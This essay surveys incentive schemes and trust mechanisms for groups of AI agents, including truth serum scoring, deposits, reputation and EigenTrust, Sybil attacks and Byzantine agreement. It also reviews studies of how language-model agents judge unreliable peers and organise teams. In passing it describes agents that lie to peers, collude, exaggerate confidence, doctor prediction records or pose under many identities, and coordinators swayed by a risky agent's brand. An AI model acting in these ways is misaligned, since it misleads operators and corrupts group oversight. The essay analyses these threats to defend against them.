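Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, asks each agent for its answer and for a forecast of how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group forecast. Suppose 40 of 100 agents say that Australia's capital is Canberra, and 60 say Sydney. The average forecasts are 25% for Canberra and 74% for Sydney. (Prelec uses geometric averages, which needn't add up to 100%.) The scores are

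Canberra: ln(40/25) = 0.47

Sydney: ln(60/74) = −0.21

A separate part of the score rewards accurate forecasts, so agents have no reason to distort those.

The method relies on agents treating their own view as some evidence of what others think. An agent that believes an answer should then expect it to be more common than the rest of the group forecasts, so it expects to score best by answering honestly. The method can also favour a well-informed minority. Agents that know Australia's capital is Canberra may also know that Sydney is a tempting mistake and forecast that many will choose it, while agents that answer Sydney may expect little disagreement.

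*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. The score heavily penalised claims to recognise the invented ones, and paying people by their scores made their answers more truthful. Claiming to recognise something that doesn't exist is close to claiming confidence without knowledge, so similar incentives might also help make agents report their confidence honestly.

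*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the truth serum as a training reward to try to make models less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. It scores responses in groups of 64. The paper notes that honesty is the best strategy only in a large enough group, and that the necessary size depends on the agents' prior beliefs, which the mechanism has no access to. A group of three reviewers may well be too small for honesty to be the best strategy.

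Coordination is a problem here as well. If all 64 responses give the same answer and forecast it with certainty, each scores ln 1, which is zero. In the version where the scores add up to zero, an honest group also averages zero, so a group that agrees on an uninformative answer scores no worse than an honest one.

### What does an agent have to lose?

An agent could also back its claim with a deposit that it loses if it is wrong. Michael Spence argued in 1973, using education as his example, that a signal must cost a weak candidate more than a strong one, or both will send it. A deposit of D meets this condition because an agent that is right with probability p expects to lose (1 − p)D, whereas a flat fee costs careless and careful agents the same.

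Suppose influence is worth 3 to an agent, and it loses a deposit of 10 if it is wrong. An agent that is right 90% of the time expects to lose 1, so it comes out 2 ahead. One that is right 60% of the time expects to lose 4, so it does better to stay silent. Any deposit between 7.5 and 30 separates the two. But if influence is worth 5 to the less accurate agent, it expects to gain 1 even with a deposit of 10. An attacker could also accept losing deposits if it profits more from an open security hole.

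Very small deposits probably do little to make agents report their confidence honestly. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) studied speakers who can send both free messages and messages that are costly to falsify. As the cost of misreporting approaches zero, his model approaches one in which talk is free.

A wager ties the stake to the stated probability. An agent that claims 95% should be willing to risk 19 points to win 1, because it would break even on average if the claim were accurate. If its true chance were 60%, it would lose an average of 7 points per bet. Accepting a bet at even odds shows only that the agent believes its chance is above 50%, so a group would need to offer several odds to find the agent's actual confidence. Like scoring rules, wagers need an outcome to settle them.

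The theory assumes that a loss matters to whoever makes the claim. A language model usually owns nothing, so its principal pays the deposit. The deposit could still influence the model if the principal retrains it after losses, or if it already considers its principal's money when deciding what to claim. Qiu and colleagues make a similar distinction for scores, which affect models that train on them or reason about how to raise them. An agent that stops running after one task, and whose results never reach training, has little to lose unless it already cares about its principal's losses. If its operator can restart it under a new name, it doesn't lose its standing either.

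Reputation is an imperfect incentive for honesty. Miller and colleagues cite a model by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which reviewers care only about convincing others of their expertise. The model has no equilibrium in which the reviewers fully reveal what they know. For instance, an agent may report an unusual finding as closer to what everyone expects than it really was, because an expert would be more likely to have found the expected result.

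### Who sets the rule and holds the stakes?

Peers can do much of the scoring themselves. The formulas can be public, so any agent with the reports can compute everyone's score. The reports must stay hidden until all are in, but agents can ensure this without a trusted authority by first publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each report. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the report, and it prevents the agent from changing the report later.

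They can also settle payments among themselves. Miller and colleagues show how to do this with at least three reviewers. Suppose the program scores A against B, B against C, and C against A. A then pays B the amount of B's score, B pays C the amount of C's, and C pays A the amount of A's. A's report can't affect what A pays, because B's score depends only on the reports from B and C. The payments add up to zero, so the three can't all profit from collusion, though they can still all end up giving uninformative answers.

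Peer prediction also requires knowing how often reviewers find faults in sound and unsound changes. Miller and colleagues propose that the center estimate these rates from past reviews. The truth serum avoids the need for these estimates by having the agents give forecasts. The work of observing outcomes is harder to share among agents, because any peer can test line 214, but the company may be the only one that learns of attacks on the released software.

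*The Honor System Does Not Scale*, an essay by a developer of such a system, proposes a compromise in which agents report their own calibration scores and a registry audits them. Each agent's weight in a vote depends on its reported score. The registry recomputes the score from the agent's journal of predictions and outcomes, and revokes the agent's certification if the two scores differ by more than a narrow margin. The author admits that the registry is an authority, but anyone can repeat its audits from the same journals. An agent could still pass with a doctored journal, so the design also relies on peers noticing that its live performance is worse than its record. The essay gives no trial results.

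Several peers can hold a deposit jointly so that none of them can release it alone, but this offers no protection if most of them are copies controlled by one party. Penalty sizes are the hardest thing to leave to the group. If the agents vote on them, they first need a way to weight those votes, and agents that gain from exaggeration will prefer small penalties. In the software review, the company is harmed by both needless delays and security breaches, so it is better placed to decide how heavily to penalize an objector for a false alarm.

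## Can agents learn whom to trust without a central registry?

An agent that cannot penalise a peer can still decide how far to rely on it next time. A central registry would help by keeping an official record of each agent, but whoever ran it would be assigning trust. Without a registry, agents have to judge their peers from their own experience, or combine that experience with what others report.

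### Learning from agreement

The approvers in the software review may have worked with the objector for weeks without learning which of its objections were right. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) tested whether people can judge an adviser without being told the correct answers. They proposed that people judge the adviser against the answers they are confident in themselves. An adviser who contradicts an answer that a person is sure of is probably wrong, but if the person was guessing, disagreement is weak evidence about the adviser.

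On a question with two options, a listener who is right with probability a agrees with an adviser who is right with probability b this often, provided their errors are independent:

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose a listener is right 70% of the time and its two advisers are right 80% and 60% of the time. It agrees with the better adviser on 62% of questions and with the worse one on 54%, which is a small difference to notice. Now suppose the listener is right on 95% of the questions it is confident about and 55% of the rest. On the confident questions, it agrees with the better adviser 77% of the time and with the worse one 59%. On the rest, the figures are 53% and 51%, so nearly all the information about which adviser is better comes from the questions the listener is confident about.

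In the first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes, shown for 160 milliseconds, contained more dots. They stated their confidence, heard a recorded answer from one of four virtual advisers, and could then revise. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. At each level of accuracy, one adviser was always right when she said she was sure, while the other was no more likely to be right when she said it. All four said it equally often, so none could win trust just by sounding confident more often. Only half the participants heard a tone after each wrong final answer.

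People without this feedback still moved their answers further towards the accurate advisers and towards those whose confidence was informative. Their trust ratings showed the same pattern but narrowly missed statistical significance. Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between the two groups, though with only 23 people in each, they could have missed a modest one.

The method fails when listener and adviser make the same mistakes. In the second experiment, one adviser was only 60% accurate but agreed with the participant's first answer 80% of the time. She agreed with 83% of the participant's wrong answers and 79% of the right ones, so her agreement should have made participants slightly less sure. Another adviser was 80% accurate but agreed only 60% of the time. Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, and accuracy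 had no detectable effect on the ratings. Accuracy did affect how far participants revised their answers, but less than agreement did.

A third experiment kept the advisers' accuracy and overall agreement equal. One adviser tended to support correct answers that the participant was sure of, another tended to support correct answers that the participant doubted, and a neutral adviser did neither. Without feedback, people put the most trust in the adviser who backed their confident answers, although only the difference between her and the neutral adviser was reliable. With feedback, they preferred the adviser who supported them when they were unsure, which is when support is most useful.

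Pescetelli and Yeung then simulated a network containing two equally accurate groups with opposite leanings. When feedback was rare and the evidence weak, agents came to trust their own group more than the other. More frequent feedback reduced the divide.

None of these experiments involved language models, but the agreement formula shows why copies of one model are a problem. If a listener is right 70% of the time, a perfect adviser agrees with it on only 70% of questions, while a copy that always gives the listener's own answer agrees on all of them. Counting only the questions on which the listener is sure raises the perfect adviser's agreement to 95%, but the copy still looks better.

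### Counting right and wrong answers

A few known outcomes can expose a shared mistake. In 2002, Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed a simple way to turn outcomes into a score, the beta reputation system. If an agent has been right r times and wrong s times, its score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes what a listener should believe about an unknown success rate after counting successes and failures. The score is the average of that distribution. A new agent starts at 50%. One that has been right 8 times out of 10 scores 75%, and one that has been right 80 times out of 100 scores 79%, because a longer record moves the score further from the starting value.

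The approvers could keep a separate count for each level of confidence. Suppose the objector has claimed about 95% confidence sixteen times and been right fourteen times. Its score at that level is 15/18, or 83%, so the approvers should give its claim odds of 5 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. The two approvers' combined odds of 16 to 1 would then outweigh the objection, though their stated 80% confidence needs the same correction first.

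Scores based on simple counts adjust slowly when an agent's reliability changes. An agent that was right 90 times out of 100 and then makes five mistakes in a row still scores 85%. The listener can give older results less weight by multiplying the old counts by 0.9 before adding each new result. The same five mistakes would lower the score from about 83% to about 53%. But the record would never hold more than ten answers' worth of evidence, so even a faultless agent couldn't score above 92%.

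The starting value also lets an unreliable agent raise its score by changing its name. An agent that got only two of its ten answers right scores 25%, but under a new name it would start again at 50%.

### Passing trust along

An approver that has never met the objector could ask other agents about it, but must then decide how much to believe them. EigenTrust weights each agent's testimony by how much others trust that agent. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presents the method, which was designed for file-sharing networks where some members supplied fake or infected files.

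Each agent subtracts its bad dealings with a peer from its good ones and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides its ratings by their total so that they add up to 1. This stops an agent from gaining influence by giving its friends enormous scores. Suppose A rates B at 3 and C at 1, B rates A at 4 and C at zero, and C rates A and B at 1 each. After the division, the ratings are:

| Rater | A | B | C |
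|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | – | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |

Each agent starts with a third of the trust. In each round, every agent passes its trust to the others in proportion to its ratings of them. In the first round, A receives all of B's third and half of C's, which makes 0.50, while B receives 0.42 and C 0.08. After another round the values are 0.46, 0.42 and 0.13, and they settle at 0.47 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.12 for C. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, Kamvar and colleagues found that the values settled in fewer than ten rounds.

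These values only rank the agents. A's 0.47 is its share of the group's trust, not its chance of being right, so it can't be used as the probability in the log-odds rule.

Now suppose that B and C praise only each other and that A has had nothing but bad dealings with both. The full method handles such alliances by returning some trust in every round to members chosen in advance:

t<sub>j</sub>(new) = (1 − a) × (c<sub>1j</sub>t<sub>1</sub> + … + c<sub>nj</sub>t<sub>n</sub>) + a × p<sub>j</sub>

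Here t<sub>j</sub> is the trust in agent j, c<sub>ij</sub> is agent i's rating of j after the division, and p<sub>j</sub> is j's share of the starting trust. The constant a sets how much returns to the starting shares. An agent with no good ratings to give, like A, also passes on its trust according to p. With a at 0.2, the results depend entirely on who receives the starting trust:

| Starting trust | A | B | C |
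|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 9% | 45% | 45% |
| All to A | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All to B | 0% | 56% | 44% |

The agents' dealings with one another are the same in every row. EigenTrust needs no central registry, because several members, picked by a fixed formula, calculate each agent's score, and a majority vote settles any differences. But someone still has to assign trust by choosing the pre-trusted members, whom Kamvar and colleagues call essential. They suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers. The method works less well if a pre-trusted member belongs to an alliance like B and C's.

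Kamvar and colleagues report that, in simulations, EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of the members colluded. The method assumes that members who supply good files also rate others honestly, but a language-model agent could review code well and still give false ratings to a competitor.

### One owner with many names

In 2002, John Douceur of Microsoft Research described the Sybil attack, in which one party gains influence by posing as many separate agents. He argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

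Suppose each newcomer must solve a puzzle that occupies one computer for a minute. An attacker with ten computers can register only ten names if all newcomers must solve the puzzle at the same time. If they can solve it at different times, the attacker can reuse the computers to register as many names as it likes. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers doesn't help, because the attacker's existing names can vouch for its new ones.

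Making it harder to join can discourage the attack. Traupman describes systems that require new users to spend computing time or pass a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. A CAPTCHA is no use where every honest member is a program. A fee or deposit for each name makes the attack more expensive, but an attacker with enough to gain will pay it.

Reputation scores can't solve the problem if they treat all agents alike. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on the agents' names. According to Traupman, Cheng and Friedman's *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) proved that every symmetric system is vulnerable in theory to Sybil attacks.

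Suppose an attacker with a poor score belongs to a network of 100 agents. It creates 100 new names and has them rate one another exactly as the original members do. The two halves of the network now look identical, so a symmetric score must rate the copy of the best agent as highly as the best agent itself. The attacker controls that copy, although it has done no useful work under that name.

This argument doesn't apply to a score that starts from a particular agent, because the copies don't have that agent's trust. Cheng and Friedman showed that some asymmetric methods are Sybil-proof, according to Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), who propose stricter requirements in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. Traupman mentions a scheme based on maximum flow, which measures how much trust can pass from one agent to another along chains of ratings, with each rating limiting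 the amount that passes through it. If an approver's only link to an attacker's names is a rating of 2, none of those names can score above 2 for that approver, however many there are. The approver must still avoid counting them as a thousand separate votes.

An authority doesn't have to supply the starting point for trust, since each agent can start from itself and its own dealings. But two agents may then give the same peer quite different scores, and a newcomer that has dealt with nobody has no trust to pass along.

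### Agreement despite faulty members

Agents may also need to settle on one answer even when some of them lie. Computer scientists call this Byzantine agreement, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must coordinate an attack despite traitors among them. A faulty agent can stay silent or tell different agents different things.

When messages may arrive late, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones. Since f members may never reply, the group has to be able to decide after hearing from all but f. But the missing members might be honest and merely slow, in which case f of those that did reply could be faulty. The honest replies must outnumber the faulty ones, so for a group of n members

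n − 2f > f, or n > 3f

Four reviewers can tolerate one faulty member. The three in the software review can't tolerate any.

The calculation requires a fixed list of members. If anyone can join under a new name, an attacker can add names until it controls more than a third of the group, so Byzantine agreement can't replace control over who joins.

The procedure can also produce agreement on a false conclusion. Suppose three of four reviewers run on the same model, and all three miss the flaw in line 214 and agree that the change is safe. None of them counts as faulty under the procedure, because each follows every step and honestly reports what it found.

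### Can language models recognise an unreliable peer?

Anthropic tested this in August 2026 by having a language model make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. The model relied on scripted reports from four scouts, one of which lied. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report. Nobody told the model that any scout might be unreliable.

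As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while Claude Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Anthropic compared the models with two fixed policies, one that averaged all the reports and one that ignored the liar once two other scouts had contradicted it. Newer models generally recovered more of the accuracy that a listener loses by trusting everyone.

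This shows that some models can learn whom to distrust without a registry or an answer key. But the conditions were favourable, since three of the four scouts were always honest. Two liars telling the same story could have used the contradiction rule to discredit an honest scout. Anthropic concludes that every model it tested understands in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but is not disposed to act on this without prompting.

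A model may also ignore a track record when it has one. *Epistemic Context Learning* trained small models to answer questions using two peers' answers and a history of five earlier rounds. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. With the peers' reasoning included, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 86.5% on mathematics problems. It still scored 81.1% when the peers swapped roles on the final question, so it was evidently judging their arguments and making little use of the history. When both peers were wrong, its score fell to 48.7%, below the 64.9% scored by a version trained to work alone.

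Their remedy is to have the model write its profiles of the peers before it sees the new question or the peers' answers to it. When the model answers, it has the profiles but no longer the history. The researchers define the history as past questions and the peers' answers to them, without the correct answers, so the model has to judge the peers partly from its own knowledge, much as Pescetelli and Yeung's participants did.

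In the hardest test, one of four peers always gave the right answer with sound reasoning, and the other three gave reasoning with deliberately planted errors. The accuracies on MMLU-Pro were:

| Model | Alone | With peers' answers | With peers' answers and profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-30B | 75.6% | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 82.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 87.8% | 98.9% |

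The test had only 90 questions, so each question counts for 1.1 percentage points, and GPT-5.2's gain over working alone amounts to three questions. The gains for the other two models are too large to dismiss as chance.

Profiles helped much less when the peers were ordinary models trying to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.6% with profiles, the same as it scored alone. The strongest peer in that test was also Gemini 3 Flash, and the researchers suspect it had nothing to add because it had the same knowledge. Identifying a reliable peer is therefore not enough if that peer makes the same mistakes as the listener.

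Five rounds of history are enough to tell peers apart when one is always right and the others are always wrong, but they are much less informative when peers differ by ordinary amounts. If one agent is right 80% of the time and another 60%, then after five answers each, the better one will have more correct answers 64% of the time, the two will tie 21% of the time, and the worse one will have more 14% of the time.

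Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, get more from a long history by using only the relevant parts. Each agent in a debate keeps a memory of earlier debates and retrieves those that resemble the current one. It then estimates how reliable a peer's present answer is:

reliability = sum of (similarity × correctness) ÷ sum of similarities

The agent scores a peer's reliability by averaging its correctness in earlier debates, weighted by how similar its response in each debate was to its current one. Correctness is 1 if the earlier response was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the agent retrieves three debates with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the peer was right in the first and third. Its reliability is (0.9 + 0.5) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5), or 0.70. The program labels responses that score above 0.55 as high confidence and those below 0.45 as low confidence, so a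 peer that was right in every retrieved debate gets the same label as one that scores 0.56.

The method also adjusts its search for past debates to how far the agents agree. When most give the same answer, it looks for a more varied set of cases, including ones in which a similar majority was wrong. Jin and colleagues report consistent improvements over earlier forms of debate on tests of mathematics, economics, engineering and factual knowledge. Their theory supports a weaker claim about shared mistakes, because halving the influence of six agents that share a misconception still leaves them with as much influence as three.

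The memory requires information about which past answers were right. In the experiments, this came from the tests' answer keys. Jin and colleagues point out that running a program or asking a separate verifier could supply it instead. The agents would then need no central record of reputations, but they would still depend on the verifier.

### What agents say about trust

An operator might try to learn whether agents trust one another by asking them. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, by Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, compared what models said about trust with what they did. The study used three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, and each conversation was between two copies of the same model.

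The researchers tried to build trust through three rounds of small talk, a prewritten friendly conversation, or instructions describing an established relationship. To measure trust, they had the model answer an 18-question scale that psychologists use for close relationships, with questions such as whether its partner was dependable. The model also played investment games in which it could profit by entrusting money to its partner. They also measured how readily the partner could persuade the model to change its mind.

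The correlations between stated trust and trust shown in behaviour ranged from small to strongly negative. Every method of building trust made the models easier to persuade, even though the arguments stayed the same. A few friendly messages could therefore increase a peer's influence without giving the listener better reason to believe it. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the high questionnaire ratings came mainly from social cues and a tendency to please.

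The advisers' accuracy affected how Pescetelli and Yeung's participants revised their answers, but not how they rated the advisers. Likewise, an operator learns more about an agent's trust in a peer by giving it good and bad advice from that peer and recording when its answers change than by asking whether it trusts the peer.

### Deferring to a name

Agents may also rely on who a peer appears to be. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied coordinators that divided work among four other agents. In every task, one of the four had a risky goal and the other three tried to serve the user. The researchers could change the model name, quality level or model family that the coordinator saw for an agent without changing the model that did the work. They collected 27,826 valid runs from 1,890 tasks across 16 combinations of model and software.

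Switching the labels that showed whether an agent belonged to the coordinator's own model family nearly tripled how often the coordinator obtained the risky response. Requiring the coordinator to consult all four agents did not ensure that it followed the best evidence. A safer response was then available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

When another agent contradicted the risky response, the coordinator still acted on the risky one in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 systems, with a range of 48.0% to 100%. Mao and colleagues recorded only 760 runs with such a contradiction, so the figure describes an uncommon situation. Another language model scored the runs, and its judgements on this measure agreed fairly well with those of human experts in a sample of 96 runs.

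Hiding the names helped most consistently of the three defences tested. Requiring checks before action helped only when the surrounding software returned enough evidence to the coordinator.

But to use a track record, a listener has to know that today's objector is the same agent that was right last week. A random but lasting label could link an agent to its record without revealing its brand. Such labels are easy to replace, so newcomers would have to start with very little trust, as Kamvar and colleagues require. Otherwise, agents with bad records would rejoin under new labels. With so little starting trust, an honest objector would have almost no influence of its own on its first day, and the approvers would have to test line 214 themselves.

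## Do agents work better under leaders they choose or leaders they are given?

The three reviewers could also settle their disagreement by following a leader. The company could appoint one, or the reviewers could come to rely on one of their own without being told to. The main controlled studies don't compare these two options. Some compare an appointed coordinator with a group of equals, and others look for leaders in groups that started without one. None has agents elect a leader or gives the lead to the most confident agent.

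### How much does a coordinator's checking help?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team: independent agents, workers under a coordinator, peers who debated over several rounds, and workers who had a coordinator but could also exchange some messages with each other. A program joined the independent agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total budget for reasoning.

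The study reports an "error amplification" factor for each arrangement, with a single agent set at 1. Independent agents had a factor of 17.2 and teams with a coordinator 4.4. This does not mean that independent agents gave seventeen times as many wrong answers. The factor is an estimate, based on the tokens in the records of each run, of how much extra work resulted from failures between agents. Kim and colleagues also divide each team's failure rate by a single agent's, and put that ratio at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they report imply even smaller differences:

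| Arrangement | Error amplification | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 53.4% |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 63.0% |
| Peers | 7.8 | 52.3% |
| Mixture | 5.1 | 54.8% |
| Coordinator | 4.4 | 53.7% |

Teams of peers had nearly twice the error amplification of teams with a coordinator but failed slightly fewer tasks. When the researchers controlled for other team features, amplification had no significant effect on success. Amplification is also hard to interpret, because it is highest for independent agents, which have no coordination that could fail.

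The error rates for each type of mistake are clearer evidence that checking works. Independent agents left out information they needed at a rate of 24.1%, compared with 11.2% for peers and 8.3% under a coordinator. For contradictions, the rates were 16.8%, 11.5% and 9.1%. A coordinator therefore reduced these errors the most, but peers achieved most of the same reduction by checking one another. Agents in the mixture misread messages or clashed over who should do what at a rate of 12.4%, the highest of any group, compared with 3.2% for peers and 1.8% under a coordinator.

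The independent agents had no vote, so their poor result isn't evidence against voting. In Choi and colleagues' tests, a simple vote among independent agents did better than debate.

### Which tasks suit a coordinator?

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the success rates for five of the six sets:

| Task | One agent | Coordinator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
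| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's official filings while a second follows regulatory news and a third looks at the company's operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent has to do these tasks in turn and may run out of budget before it has looked deeply into any of them.

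The Minecraft tasks don't divide well. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the wall. In a team, the coordinator assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work to do. The team used up its budget on messages. Teams of peers did better than teams with a coordinator, but both did much worse than one agent alone.

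Peers beat the coordinator by 2.8 percentage points on web research and 4.3 on office work. On the sixth set, which involved running commands on a computer, the coordinator lowered success from 34.4% to 27.8%. That set and the software repairs used only 20 problems for each combination, so any single result from them could easily be off by 20 points.

The study's most reliable finding is that a team adds little once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. A lower single-agent success rate doesn't guarantee that a team will help, as the results on web research show. Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model of team performance, which explains about 37% of the variation in success among combinations not used to build it. A simpler version that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so detailed measurements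 of how the agents coordinate add very little. The full model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out combinations, compared with 20% by chance, but these came from the same six sets of tasks. It predicted success rates poorly on a set that the researchers had left out entirely.

The most capable agent in a team may not belong in charge. On web research, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong coordinator, whichever company's models were used. With Anthropic's models, a weak coordinator with strong workers scored 42%, while an all-strong team scored 32%. OpenAI's and Google's mixed teams did worse than their all-strong teams, so the 42% may be specific to Anthropic's models. Still, putting the most capable agent in charge of each mixed team would have left the searching and reading to weaker agents, and ability seems to have mattered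 more in that work than in coordination.

### Picking a role after seeing finished work

Peers need some way to divide the work if nobody does it for them. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared four procedures that differ in what an agent knows when it takes on its role. In the first, a coordinator assigns everyone a role, and all the workers then work at the same time. In the second, agents take turns in a fixed order. Each sees the finished work of those before it, then chooses its own role or decides to contribute nothing. In the third, all agents announce the roles they intend to take, then make their final choices. In the fourth, they choose simultaneously, knowing only which roles agents took on earlier tasks. A pilot with eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini gave these results:

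| Procedure | What guides an agent's role | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The coordinator's instructions | 0.640 |
| Fixed order | Finished work on this task | 0.724 |
| Announcements | Other agents' stated intentions | 0.510 |
| Full autonomy | Roles taken on earlier tasks | 0.503 |

The fixed order scored 44% higher than full autonomy. It also beat the coordinator in a later test with sixteen agents, by 14% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 12% with both DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

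These percentages are relative. Another language model marked each piece of work from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and the score is the total divided by 16. The 14% gain is the difference between 14.0 and 12.3 marks out of 16, and the 44% gain is that between 11.6 and 8.0.

Announcing intentions barely helped. Dochkina's explanation is that an intention may change before the work begins, while finished work shows what an agent has contributed. This difference also matters for trust, because a reviewer that announces it is the right one to examine security is making a claim about itself that takes no effort, much like stating its confidence. If it has already pointed to line 214, the next reviewer can check that finding and add to it.

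Dochkina set the order in which the agents worked, which determined how much each agent knew and whose work it could influence, so the result doesn't show that agents organise themselves best without authority. The two leading procedures also differ in more than who chooses the roles. Under the fixed order, agents could read and improve on earlier work, whereas the coordinator's agents worked in parallel. A fairer comparison would have the coordinator assign the roles and then let the agents work in turn, each reading the earlier work.

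The study has other weaknesses. Its single author used invented tasks and had no human check the model's grading. Scores varied greatly between setups. In one experiment with designed structures and 32 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.689 and the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971. Under the fixed order, on a different mix of tasks, Claude scored 0.875. Dochkina takes Claude's improvement as a sign that strong models benefit most from freedom, but differences in the tasks and the number of agents could also explain it.

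There is less evidence that weaker models need more structure. In a separate test with eight agents, Claude scored 0.594 when agents organised themselves freely and 0.574 with fixed roles, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 and 0.574. Dochkina concludes that freedom harms models below a certain level of ability, and that GLM-5 is below it. But that test didn't compare the fixed order with a coordinator. When she did compare them, GLM-5 gained about as much from the fixed order as DeepSeek did, and GPT-4.1-mini also did best under the fixed order. So a weaker model may do badly with no structure but still work well with a little.

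### When a scoring program settles disputes

Finished work is an even better guide when agents can measure how good it is. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents twelve long tasks, such as speeding up a program or writing a formal proof. A program could score every attempt, and only the best one counted. Teams of ten agents, all running Qwen3.8-27B, worked for twelve hours and shared a forum where any agent could post notes. They had no manager or assigned roles.

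On eight of the twelve tasks, the average team did better than the best of ten agents working alone. On a task that involved classifying the points in a network, the average team scored 79.0 and the best lone agent scored 69.1. Both setups used ten agents for the same length of time, so the researchers attribute the difference to what the agents shared. They mostly posted what they had tried and how it had scored, with tags such as "WIN" and "FAIL". In one run, an agent found a better solution, and within ten minutes six of its eight teammates had copied and submitted it.

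An agent whose solution scored well gained followers even without a title or reputation, and its teammates could check the score themselves. Habits also spread by example. On a task about tracing the source of groundwater pollution, after one agent began announcing its experiments before running them, 88% of its teammates started doing the same.

Copying can hurt performance in large groups. Scores fell on all four tasks where the researchers enlarged a single team from 64 agents to 100. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four, by 8% to 30%. The researchers suggest that large teams settle on one approach too soon, while separate teams can pursue different ones. The largest teams also had a less complete index of the forum, which may have lowered their scores too.

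Wang and colleagues then replaced the forum with a manager that assigned work and collected reports. On the three tasks they show results for, these teams did worse than both leaderless teams and independent agents at every budget. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average leaderless team scored 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn about each other's findings only through it.

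This test, like Dochkina's, changed two things at once. The team gained a manager and lost its forum, so the result may reflect the harm of cutting agents off from one another more than the harm of being managed. Kim and colleagues' mixed design comes closer to separating the two, since its workers had a coordinator and could also exchange some messages. It scored 60.4% on financial analysis, slightly below both the coordinator alone and the peers alone. But it averaged 44 turns per task, compared with 28 under a coordinator, and all teams had the same reasoning budget, so the messages may have left less of that budget for useful work. None of the three studies tested a manager whose workers could all read a shared forum with little extra computation.

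### Leaders whom nobody appointed

A group without a manager can still come to depend on one agent. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such leaders in *SILO-BENCH* by splitting the data for a calculation among 2 to 100 agents. Every agent had to submit the same correct answer, so each needed information from the others. The researchers assigned no special roles, although some of the instructions suggested that the group consider finding a coordinator.

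When the task was to find the largest number in the group's data, a leader often made sense. In one run with twenty agents, nearly all the messages went to Agent 0, which only had to compare twenty numbers. In another task, five agents sent their partial results to Agent 0, which worked out the average and sent it back. All five submitted the right answer within four rounds. Agent 0 differed from the others only in its number and its share of the data. The others may have chosen it because the lowest-numbered agent was easy to agree on, not because of any sign of ability.

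Leaders didn't reliably help, however. Liu and colleagues counted an agent as a leader if it received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages:

| Type of task | Runs with a leader | Success with a leader | Success without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine simple results from every agent | 27.5% | 56.8% | 62.1% |
| Pass results along a chain of neighbours | 21.8% | 23.5% | 59.0% |
| Reorganise the whole group's data | 23.8% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

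The hardest tasks included sorting all the numbers into a single list. An agent that tries to do this for everyone has to take in the entire list, and the researchers think such leaders became overwhelmed. That is plausible, but the table shows only a correlation. Groups that are already failing might turn to one agent for help. Group size could also explain some of the correlation, since the best model in the study never succeeded on the hardest tasks with 50 or more agents, and leaders may be more common in groups that large.

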